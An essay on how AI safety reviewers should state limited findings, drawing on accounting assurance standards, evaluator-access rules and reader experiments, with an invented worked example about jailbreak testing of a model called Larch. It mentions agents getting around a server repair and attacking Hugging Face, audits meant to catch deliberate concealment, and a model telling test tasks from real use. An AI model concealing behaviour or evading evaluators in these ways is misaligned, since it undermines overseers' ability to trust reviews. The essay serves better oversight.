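Suppose 40 of the systems that reviewers inspect have a serious fault, and the reviewers find it in 30 and miss it in ten, a miss rate of 25%. If four of the misses become public and companies disclose six of the successes, an outsider will count four misses in ten cases, or 40%. If one miss becomes public and companies disclose 19 successes, the outsider will count one in 20, or 5%, even though the reviewers' work is the same.

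Dividing the known misses by the number of reviews doesn't show how often reviews miss serious faults either. Four misses in 100 reviews would give 4%, but 60 of the systems had no serious fault to miss. Some of the six missed faults that are still undiscovered may also come to light next year.

Some kinds of failure are more likely than others to become public. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o had become too flattering, and Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A model that gives slightly worse answers to one group of customers may never make the news. Companies also choose which incidents outsiders get to investigate.

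Successful warnings are even harder to count. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped a planned release over safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Because the public never used the model, later events can't show whether the concerns were justified.

People would also disagree about what counts as a miss. The government acted on Amazon's jailbreak as a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. GPT-4o's designers noticed a problem, but the company released the update anyway. METR drew too much reassurance from OpenAI's incidents in June, but nobody had asked it to test the monitoring. Depending on the definition, the number of misses in these three cases ranges from zero to three.

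To calculate a real miss rate, researchers would need a list of reviews and the faults each team had looked for, compiled before anyone knew how the systems would turn out. They would then have to follow all the systems equally closely, including those that never made headlines. METR has urged AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents where agents misbehave, which would provide part of the follow-up. The list of reviews would have to include those that companies never published.

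## Rules for stating what a limited review found

Accountants have long had to state conclusions from limited reviews, and their rules cover many of the problems that AI reviewers now face. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the international auditing standards board (IAASB), applies to reviews of things other than past accounts, such as a company's sustainability figures or its compliance with a law.

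### Limited and reasonable assurance

An accountant working to this standard can offer either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, she reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects" with a law. For limited assurance, she does less work and accepts a higher risk. She might examine fewer items, or ask staff how a control works instead of testing it. She then states her conclusion in negative form, saying that, on the evidence she gathered, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company broke the law in any material way.

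Readers can't tell how much to rely on a limited review's conclusion unless they know how thorough the review was. The reviewer's report must therefore summarise the work, usually in more detail than after a full audit, and state that the review gives substantially less assurance than a full audit would have. She may also list procedures she left out.

The IAASB requires the accountant to plan at least enough work to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Anything from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance counts as limited, and the board says the level usually can't be put into numbers. It calls the chance that the work misses a material error "detection risk", which is 1 − d in the Bayes formula for clean results. Accountants don't have to publish an estimate of this risk, so their limited conclusions omit it, as do most clean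 results from AI reviews. But for many kinds of review, accountants can rely on generally accepted practice, which AI reviewers mostly lack.

An accountant who notices a sign of a material error must keep investigating until she can conclude either that a material error is unlikely or that there is one. She can't just finish her planned work and report that nothing definite turned up. Under this rule, the people who tested GPT-4o in April 2025 and felt that something was slightly off would have had to investigate further before anyone reported that the tests had found no problems. A team with a fixed deadline can follow the rule only if it reserves some days for further investigation.

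She also needs suitable criteria to judge the company against, and the IAASB doesn't relax this requirement for limited assurance. AI reviewers often lack agreed criteria. When Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether such a narrow jailbreak mattered. The reviewers' clean result would have been easier to interpret if they had decided beforehand what would count as a serious failure.

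### When evidence is missing

An accountant has a scope limitation when she has no way to get enough evidence, for example because someone accidentally destroyed the records, the event she needed to observe happened before she arrived, or the company refused access. Her response depends on how much the missing evidence could matter.

| Situation | What the accountant does | A comparable AI review |
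|---|---|---|
| The gap could hide a material problem, but only in one area | Gives a qualified conclusion, worded "except for" that area | Reviewers report on a model's safeguards, except for a tool they couldn't test |
| The gap could affect the whole conclusion | Disclaims, meaning that she states no conclusion and explains why, or withdraws | Apollo Research declined to draw a conclusion about the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 |
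| The company adds a new restriction partway through | Considers withdrawing | A company cuts off access to internal records in the second week |
| The proposed terms are so tight that she expects to disclaim | Doesn't accept the work as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires it | A company offers two days and a selection of records that it has picked itself |

The last row resembles the original terms of the investigation inside OpenAI. In their first draft, the researchers stated that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, which is close to a disclaimer. An accountant might have had to turn that job down, and the public would then have lost the two later visits and their findings.

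In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, an accountant carries out specified checks and reports what she finds, without drawing an overall conclusion. The same approach would suit many short AI inspections. Reviewers could report, for example, that they tried 400 attacks and three succeeded, and attach the transcripts, without giving an opinion on whether the system is safe.

Accountants also have rules for assurances from the company under review, which they call written representations. The accountant must ask the company to confirm in writing that it has given her all the relevant information it knows of. Such statements can't replace other evidence she could reasonably expect to get. METR's checklist of questions for OpenAI is similar, but METR often had no other evidence to check the answers against.

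A refusal to sign can count as evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to go further and draw adverse inferences whenever a company refuses access without adequate justification. The accounting standard reserves an adverse conclusion for cases where the accountant has found a material and pervasive error. A refusal normally leads to a qualified conclusion, a disclaimer or a withdrawal. The accountants' approach seems the better default for AI, because a company may have a legitimate secret to protect. Either way, the report should list what the reviewers asked for and didn't get.

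One report can also contain conclusions of different strengths. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a model report that combines reasonable and limited assurance on one company's sustainability report, and another in which the accountant disclaims a conclusion. An AI review team that spent three weeks on hacking and two days on biology could likewise give separate conclusions, so that readers don't trust the hurried biology work more because the hacking work was careful.

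### Dates, scope and methods

In penetration testing, a company hires people to break into its computer systems and report how they did it. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* warns that such testing isn't a comprehensive evaluation of an organisation's security. The scope is often narrow because testers have limited resources, especially time, while attackers can take as long as they need. Testers also tend to avoid methods that might crash the system. NIST therefore recommends a written plan that covers the scope, limitations, assumptions, resources and timeline.

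A reader also needs to know which methods the testers used, because the same result can mean different things. In a covert test, the company's technical staff don't know about the test. The testers have to work slowly to avoid notice, normally use the most basic weaknesses they find, and may stop after reaching an agreed level of access. A report of one weakness is therefore not evidence that there was only one. The same applies when an AI red team stops after finding its first universal jailbreak.

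NIST says that hands-on testing is less likely to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration than a review of documents and settings is. A penetration test that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence about matters such as who holds an old shared password.

Penetration testers usually say that their findings describe the system as it was on the dates of the test. Similarly, when accountants report on a process, such as a company's system of controls, they normally limit their conclusion to the period they examined and don't promise that the process will keep working. They don't have to keep checking after dating the report, but they must respond if they learn of something that would have changed it. They must also consider what happened between the end of their work and the report's date. METR handled this gap for Claude Mythos 5.2 by dating its observations.

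In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) expect conclusions about a model to go out of date first, those about logging and access controls to last longer, and those about who has the authority to stop a release to last longest. A single expiry date for a whole report would therefore be too late for some findings and too early for others.

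Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding should lapse automatically when one of its key assumptions no longer holds. This is better than a fixed expiry date, but it works only if somebody notices the change. If OpenAI's server repair had received a clean report, nobody at the company would have known to withdraw it when agents got around the repair in July 2026.

### Rules on time and access

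Europe's code of practice has the most specific AI rule on evaluation time. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, evaluators should have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results. The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. A company could still argue that a familiar test needs less time.

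Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major model came out about every 110 days. At that pace, a review of 20 business days (four weeks) takes up about a quarter of the time between releases.

The chapter also says that evaluators should get, where appropriate, the model's activations, its written reasoning, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They should also get relevant training data and past test results, enough computing power to repeat failed runs, and engineers' help with bugs that could make the model look less able than it is. The company may not store or analyse outside evaluators' test questions and answers without their permission, which makes it harder to train a later model on the test.

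Companies that follow the code must bring in outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies when a company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find anyone qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that qualifies as a safe reference. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, find that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, and know of no difference likely to increase the risk materially.

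That second exception amounts to a clean result from the company's own limited review. The code calls for a wide safety margin to cover measurement error. But a company that hasn't looked hard for differences will know of few, and the exception then removes the outsiders who might have found more.

The code calls for "appropriate" access without settling what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to fill the gap:

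- Black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates and low-risk models.
- Grey-box access with substantial information, for models with significantly greater abilities.
- White-box access with comprehensive information, for sudden leaps in ability or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

The last condition is hard to meet. Many pre-release reviews are meant to inform the decision to release a model, but when the proposal came out in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

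AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Tying access to the question makes sense, since a team looking for a jailbreak needs less access than a team looking for a backdoor. But somebody has to decide what is sufficient. If the company decides and the evaluators disagree, the evaluators could report a scope limitation, as accountants do.

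### Rules on disclosure

Many evaluation reports leave out the facts a reader needs to apply any of these rules. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing reports and found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access. The paper proposes a standard card with six headings: who the auditors were, what they covered, their methods, their resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

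Canada's AI Safety Institute gives similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry (ISED). Evaluators should share as much as they can by default, so that readers can judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. Some details have to stay private, since a published jailbreak helps attackers and published test questions can end up in training data. But evaluators can nearly always publish the number of attempts and the hours they spent.

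STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, covers what developers disclose about evaluations in their own model reports. It started with tests of chemical and biological abilities.

Government guidance is more developed for automated tests than for red teaming. A best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover red teaming or the interpretation of results. It refers readers to AI 800-2, NIST's 2026 guidance, which covers automated benchmarks. Neither document gives much guidance on how to report that a team searched for a jailbreak for two weeks and found none.

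### Four levels of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues make a more complete attempt to adapt the accountants' system. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
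| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, detailed safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence, and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
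| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

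The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026, only AAL-1 was ready for use. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

Higher levels partly mean that auditors examine more of the company. An audit of one product can be accurate and still miss a riskier system elsewhere, a mistake the paper calls "portfolio blindness". For example, METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol didn't cover the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

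Time, access and breadth don't always increase together. The investigation inside OpenAI took six days on site, which is short even for AAL-1, but the researchers read internal records that an AAL-1 audit would rarely include. Because it fits none of the four levels well, a reader would learn more from its dates, data and questions than from its level.

### The model sentence for the lowest level

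Brundage and colleagues give an example of a conclusion for AAL-1. It states that the evaluation lasted three weeks and used API access, meaning that the team sent requests to the model through software, and then gives the finding: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks."

A statement of findings is much better than "the system is safe" if it includes the team's time and type of access, covers a single ability, and describes what the team found instead of asserting what the system can't do. If the team found no sign of the ability, it can report that in the negative form accountants use for limited reviews.

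A statement that a review found no sign of an ability doesn't show how much effort went into the search. In an illustration from the UK AI Security Institute, a model succeeds at a hacking task 5% of the time with a budget of two million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A team that makes ten attempts with the smaller budget has a 60% chance of seeing no success. With the larger budget, the chance is 3%. Either team could spend three weeks and publish the same statement. If readers initially thought the model was equally likely to have this ability or lack it entirely, they should put the probability that it has the ability at 37% after the first team sees no success, and at 3% after the second team does.

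The detection probability is also missing, as is any sign of how the team might estimate it, such as a trial with planted faults. Readers can't tell whether the filters were on, so they don't know whether the result concerns the model or its filters.

The word "reliably" causes a different problem, because a team can use it to leave out successes. Suppose the system produced a working attack in two of 50 attempts. The team could decide that 4% isn't reliable and publish the sentence unchanged, even though many readers would care more that the system can produce a working attack at all. The word "novel" can be used in a similar way. A team can avoid this by setting the threshold in advance and reporting every success, even if the success rate falls below the threshold.

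Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-1 audit can't detect abilities that need sophisticated elicitation. A skilled attacker would use that kind of elicitation, but their example conclusion doesn't mention the limit. They do want the full report to set out the scope, level of assurance and reasoning as well, but a company's announcement may quote the conclusion and leave out the rest.

### Whether a low level gives false comfort

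One objection to the scheme is that a named level can make a weak review look like a certificate. A company could announce that its model had "achieved AI Assurance Level 1" after a three-week review in which the auditors accepted most of the company's statements without verifying them. Many readers would notice the word "assurance" and never learn what Level 1 meant.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't count such a review as an audit. They argue that it is still a reasonable place to start because it provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment.

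That reply is convincing when the reviewers find something. UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would have been just as useful under any label. When the reviewers find nothing, the reply works only if readers don't take more comfort from the result than the evidence supports. If an audit has a 10% chance of detecting a serious fault, then by Bayes' rule a clean result should lower the probability of such a fault from 30% to only 28%. If the label persuades readers that the probability is 5%, they are further from the right answer than if nobody had done the audit. Researchers have studied how readers respond to cautious wording.

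The accountants' minimum for limited assurance is a partial safeguard. A review that could move a well-informed reader only from 30% to 28% would probably not count as "clearly more than inconsequential", so an accountant shouldn't offer even limited assurance based on it. The IAASB also recognises that a wrong conclusion can have such serious consequences that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to the people relying on it. Whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is surely such a question. Reviewers with three weeks and an API account could still publish what they did and what they found, but they should probably not attach an assurance level.

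## How readers understand cautious conclusions, and wording that helps

Accountants' cautious wording protects readers only if readers notice it and trust the result less because of it. In experiments, investors and lenders often notice the wording, but many seem to lower their trust too little.

### Investors and lenders

In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) gave figures on water use at a fictional electronics company to 117 MBA students, who played investors, and 110 experienced auditors. Some people in each group read an auditor's report giving reasonable assurance on the figures. The others read a report giving limited assurance, which explained that the auditor had done substantially less work. Everyone then rated their confidence in the figures from 1 to 11.

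| Readers | Confidence with reasonable assurance | Confidence with limited assurance | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |
| Investors | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |

The investors' confidence fell about half as far as the auditors'. The investors knew the assurance level, because they had to answer a question about it correctly before they could continue. People who skim a press release probably adjust even less. The auditors know how much work a limited review involves, but that doesn't make their ratings the right answer. The evidence that the two drops differ is also fairly weak (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test, or about 0.08 on a two-sided one).

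Quick and Sayar (2021), in *The impact of assurance on compliance management systems on bank directors' decisions*, tested 105 German bank directors. The directors read about a fictional lubricants company and its system for making sure staff obey the law. In one version, the reviewer had confirmed the processes "as effective", while in another, the reviewer reported that "significant process errors were not detected". The directors then said how likely they were to lend to the company.

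| Who reviewed the system | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Audit firm | 74% | 65% |
| Technical inspection body | 56% | 44% |
| Nobody | 38% | 38% |

The assurance level affected lending but had no clear effect on how much the directors said they relied on the system, and Quick and Sayar call their overall results on this point inconclusive. The reviewer's identity mattered more. Directors were more willing to lend after a limited review by an audit firm than after a fuller one by the inspection body, though each of these groups had fewer than 20 people. Readers could similarly give a three-week test too much weight because a well-known AI evaluator ran it.

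Other experiments had mixed results on how much the level of assurance matters. Quick and Gauch (2021), in *Is assurance on risk management systems relevant for bankers' decisions?*, found that the level had no significant effect on 145 German bankers. In *Assurance on CSR reports*, which covers companies' reports on social responsibility, 69 bank directors responded more strongly to reasonable assurance. Pillsbury, in *Limited Assurance Engagements*, found that bankers overestimated the assurance from reviews of interim accounts and underestimated it for reviews of financial forecasts. A more cautious tone throughout would therefore correct readers who overestimate the assurance but mislead those who already underestimate it.

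Low and Boo (2012) tested a more promising remedy in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*. A contrasting statement explains how the work differs from that of the other kind of review. Without one, readers couldn't tell limited from reasonable assurance. Well-informed readers could when only the limited report had the statement, as the rules then required, but less informed readers could only when both reports had it. An AI review team can similarly add a sentence on what a fuller review would have included.

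### Probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives words such as "likely" fixed numerical meanings. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, and others saw a numerical range beside each word. The table gives the median estimates.

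| Term | IPCC's meaning | Estimate from words alone | Estimate from words with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Showing people the IPCC's numerical range alongside the word cut the share of estimates outside that range from 53% to 41%. That is a useful improvement, but many people still relied on their own sense of the word with the definition in front of them.

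A separate list of definitions helped much less. Some volunteers who saw only the words could open the IPCC's definitions at any time. Only 7.5% of them gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay wholly within the official one, compared with 4.6% of those without the definitions. A glossary at the back of an AI evaluation report would probably help about as little.

The tendency to read these words as closer to 50% extends beyond one American campus. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, which found the tendency in every sample. Putting numbers beside the words improved understanding and made interpretations more similar across languages, which would help with an AI report that several governments will read.

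A reviewer who calls a dangerous ability "very unlikely" may alarm readers more than intended, and one who offers "limited assurance" may reassure them too much. Numbers can help with both problems if evidence supports them. Budescu and colleagues advise matching the precision of a statement to the precision of the evidence. A team that can't defend a probability can still report counts, such as how many attempts it made or how many planted faults it found.

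They also warn about vague descriptions of events. One of their sentences concerned a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents, and readers may disagree about what counts as large or abrupt as well as about the probability. "A serious cyberattack" is vague in the same way.

### "No evidence" statements

Cummings (2015), in *The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health*, asked 879 members of the public to read short passages in which someone reported no evidence of a danger or a cause. Participants then said whether they accepted the implied conclusion, for example that a new asthma drug was safe. The passages varied in whether all the relevant evidence was available yet and in how thoroughly anyone had searched it.

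| Evidence and search | Accepted in an invented case | Accepted in a real case |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence, thorough search | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Complete evidence, limited search | 33% | 17.6% |
| Incomplete evidence, thorough search | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| Incomplete evidence, limited search | 10.3% | 20% |

These readers judged rather well. Most accepted the conclusion when the search was thorough and the evidence complete, and most rejected it otherwise. But they were given a description of the search, which the public often doesn't get.

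In the late 1980s and early 1990s, British officials repeatedly said there was no evidence that BSE, a brain disease of cattle, could spread to people. This was true, but the disease can take decades to appear, so nobody could have expected much evidence yet. In March 1996, the government announced that BSE had spread to people. Cummings takes the public's dismay as a sign that many had understood "no evidence" to mean that it couldn't happen.

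Experts make this mistake in their own papers, before any journalist sees them. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 63 statements in which researchers interpreted a result that wasn't statistically significant. In 18 of them, the researchers claimed that there was no effect.

Trained readers can also misread specialised phrases. Editors of heart journals proposed using "associated with" for results that don't come from randomised trials, to signal weaker evidence of a cause. In *Evidence-informed language*, only 48.5% of the medical students and physicians surveyed ranked the phrases as the editors intended. "Nothing has come to our attention" is a similar signal, and few readers of an AI company's announcement will have learned what it means.

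This evidence comes from fields other than AI, mainly accounting, climate science and health, and much of it concerns invented cases in which the readers had nothing at stake. We can't infer from the size of an effect among German bank directors how large it would be among ministers reading about a language model. The advice more likely to carry over is to describe the search, put numbers beside the words and explain what a fuller review would have added.

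### Rewriting "The system was found to be safe"

Suppose the four researchers have finished their three-week test of the hacking safeguards on a model called Larch, and the company wants to announce, "The system was found to be safe."

That sentence omits who made the finding, and "safe" covers every possible risk. The first improvement adds the reviewers, the version and the dates: "Four outside researchers tested Larch 2.1 from 5 to 23 October 2026 and found it safe." The version matters because the company replaced Larch 2.0 during the first week.

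The next thing to report is the effort spent on the search, which was 240 person-hours. Four people working for three weeks have 480, but these researchers spent 96 getting their software to work, lost 32 to the change of version, and spent 72 testing their own methods and 40 writing up. Reporting 480 would make the search look twice as long as it was. The researchers also used $60,000 worth of computing.

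They should then describe their access, which was an ordinary account with all the filters on.

The inspectors can now report what they looked for and what they found instead of calling the system "safe". They looked for a universal jailbreak, which they defined in advance as a method that produces usable instructions for at least eight of ten forbidden hacking tasks. They found none. Three methods worked on one or two tasks each, and leaving these out would make the result look cleaner than it was.

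The company assured the researchers that Larch 2.1 was the version it would release. The researchers had no way to check this, so they have to state it as an assumption in their conclusion.

To test their methods, the researchers had asked company staff who weren't involved in the review to prepare twelve copies of the system and plant a universal jailbreak in some of them. The researchers spent six hours on each copy without knowing how many contained a jailbreak, and found six of the eight. The two they missed worked only in conversations of more than 20 messages, so they learned of a weakness in their methods that they would otherwise not have known about.

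Finally, they add what the result doesn't cover and when it expires. A fixed date is a useful backstop, because nobody may tell readers when the system changes. The finished paragraph reads:

> From 5 to 23 October 2026, four of us tested the hacking safeguards of Larch 2.1. We spent 240 person-hours and $60,000 of computing looking for a universal jailbreak, using an ordinary account with all filters on. We decided in advance to count as universal any method that produced usable instructions for at least eight of ten forbidden tasks. We found none, though three methods worked on one or two tasks each. We relied on the company's statement that this is the version it will release. When we tried our methods on copies of the system for six hours each, we found six of eight planted universal jailbreaks. We missed both that needed more than 20 messages, so Larch could easily have one of that kind.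 We did not test other types of misuse, languages other than English, or the model without its filters, all of which a fuller review would include. This conclusion expires when the company changes the model, filters or instructions, when someone publishes an attack that defeats similar filters, or on 31 January 2027, whichever comes first.

A reader can use this to update an estimate. Someone who began with a 30% estimate that Larch had a universal jailbreak, and who takes six out of eight as the detection probability, should lower the estimate to about 10%. But eight planted jailbreaks are too few for a precise figure. The 95% interval for the detection probability runs from 35% to 97%, which would put the reader's estimate anywhere from 22% down to 1%. Larch also got 240 hours of searching instead of six, which should make detection more likely, but a real jailbreak may be harder to find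 than a planted one.

### Weak and sound wording

The same team might have to report other kinds of result. These examples are also invented.

| Conclusion | Weak wording | Sound wording |
|---|---|---|
| Existence finding | "The safeguards may be vulnerable in certain circumstances." | "We got past the safeguards. On 14 October, one prompt made Larch 2.1 write working attack code in four of five attempts. We don't know how many other prompts would work." |
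| Clean result | "There is no evidence that the model sabotages research." | "We saw no sabotage in 400 simulated research tasks. Our method caught five of ten planted saboteurs. The model could tell our tasks from real work when we asked, so it may behave differently in use." |
| Bound | "The system blocks 99.9% of harmful requests." | "Fewer than 1 in 800 of September's answers were harmful (95% upper bound). We scored 3,000 answers that the company says it chose at random, using a program that catches about 80% of harmful ones. This figure does not apply to deliberate attacks." |

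The weak existence finding is too cautious. The reviewers have the attack code, so "may be vulnerable" only makes it easier for the company to ignore them. They are uncertain about how common the fault is, and the sound version expresses doubt about that instead.

A report that says only "we found no evidence of a problem" could follow a month of hard searching or no search at all. In a post on a Cochrane blog about medical evidence, Martin Burton illustrates the confusion with an invented pill called unicornal, which is supposed to help people see in the dark. In the imagined trial, one person in the pill group and one in the placebo group can see in the dark. "This study provides no evidence that unicornal is effective" is a different claim from "unicornal does not improve vision in the dark", but Burton admits that the difference can be hard to see. Readers will see it more easily if the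 reviewers describe how they searched.

The weak bound contains an easily missed mistake. The reviewers measured harmful answers as a share of all answers, but somebody restated this as the share of harmful requests that the system blocks. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a system could answer every harmful request and still be within the bound of 1 harmful answer in 800.

### When to give no conclusion

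A clean result is worth reporting as a conclusion only if the reviewers would probably have found the fault had it been there. If the four researchers had found just one of the eight planted jailbreaks, their clean result would lower the estimated chance of a universal jailbreak only from 30% to about 27%. They should then publish what they did and draw no conclusion about universal jailbreaks.

Declining to give a conclusion is also right when the method can't reach the fault, as when reviewers who can only send requests look for a backdoor with a secret trigger, or when a model recognises the scenarios in which it might misbehave. It is also right when reviewers learn in the last week that the company has changed the system so much that they tested what is effectively a different system, or when the experts grading the answers disagree so often that nobody can tell a success from a failure.

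A team can decline to answer one question and still answer the others. It should nearly always report existence findings, however poor the rest of the inspection was.

Setting the threshold beforehand helps. For instance, the team could agree to give no conclusion if it finds fewer than half of the planted faults. Otherwise it may be tempted to give a conclusion only when the result is welcome. The wording has to be blunt, since readers could mistake silence for a pass: "We reach no conclusion about backdoors in Larch 2.1. Our methods would almost certainly have missed one, so this is not a clean result." The team should also say what evidence would settle the matter and how long it would take to get, because the company or the government may have to decide anyway.

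### Whether long caveats make a report useless

A minister with ten minutes to read, or an executive about to launch a product, may not read a paragraph of about 170 words that lists three conditions under which its conclusion expires. They want to know whether to go ahead. If every sentence is qualified, they may ignore all the qualifications or conclude that the reviewers learned nothing.

The reader experiments give this objection some support. Investors in the study by Bhaskar and colleagues seem to have adjusted too little even after reading an explicit warning and answering a question about it. A longer warning might not have helped. Some caveats are also worth cutting. "No amount of testing can guarantee safety" is true of every review, so it doesn't help anyone tell a good review from a bad one. A caveat is worth including if it could change somebody's decision. The caveat about long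 conversations could, because the company might limit conversation length until someone has tested longer ones.

But dropping the limits altogether would give decision-makers a clear answer to a question that the reviewers didn't investigate. A better solution is a headline that is short enough to repeat and includes its most important limit:

> In 240 hours, we found no universal hacking jailbreak in Larch 2.1, using methods that missed two of eight planted ones.

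The headline takes five seconds to read, and the paragraph can follow for readers who need it. "Missed two of eight" is better here than "found six of eight" because a hurried reader could mistake the second for a good score for Larch. The limit belongs in the same sentence as the result because a company will often quote only one sentence. The reviewers can also require, as a condition of their work, that the company quote the headline in full.

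The team can test such a headline before publishing by showing it to ten people who know nothing about the review and asking them how likely it is that Larch has a universal jailbreak. If most of them answer "zero", the headline needs rewriting.
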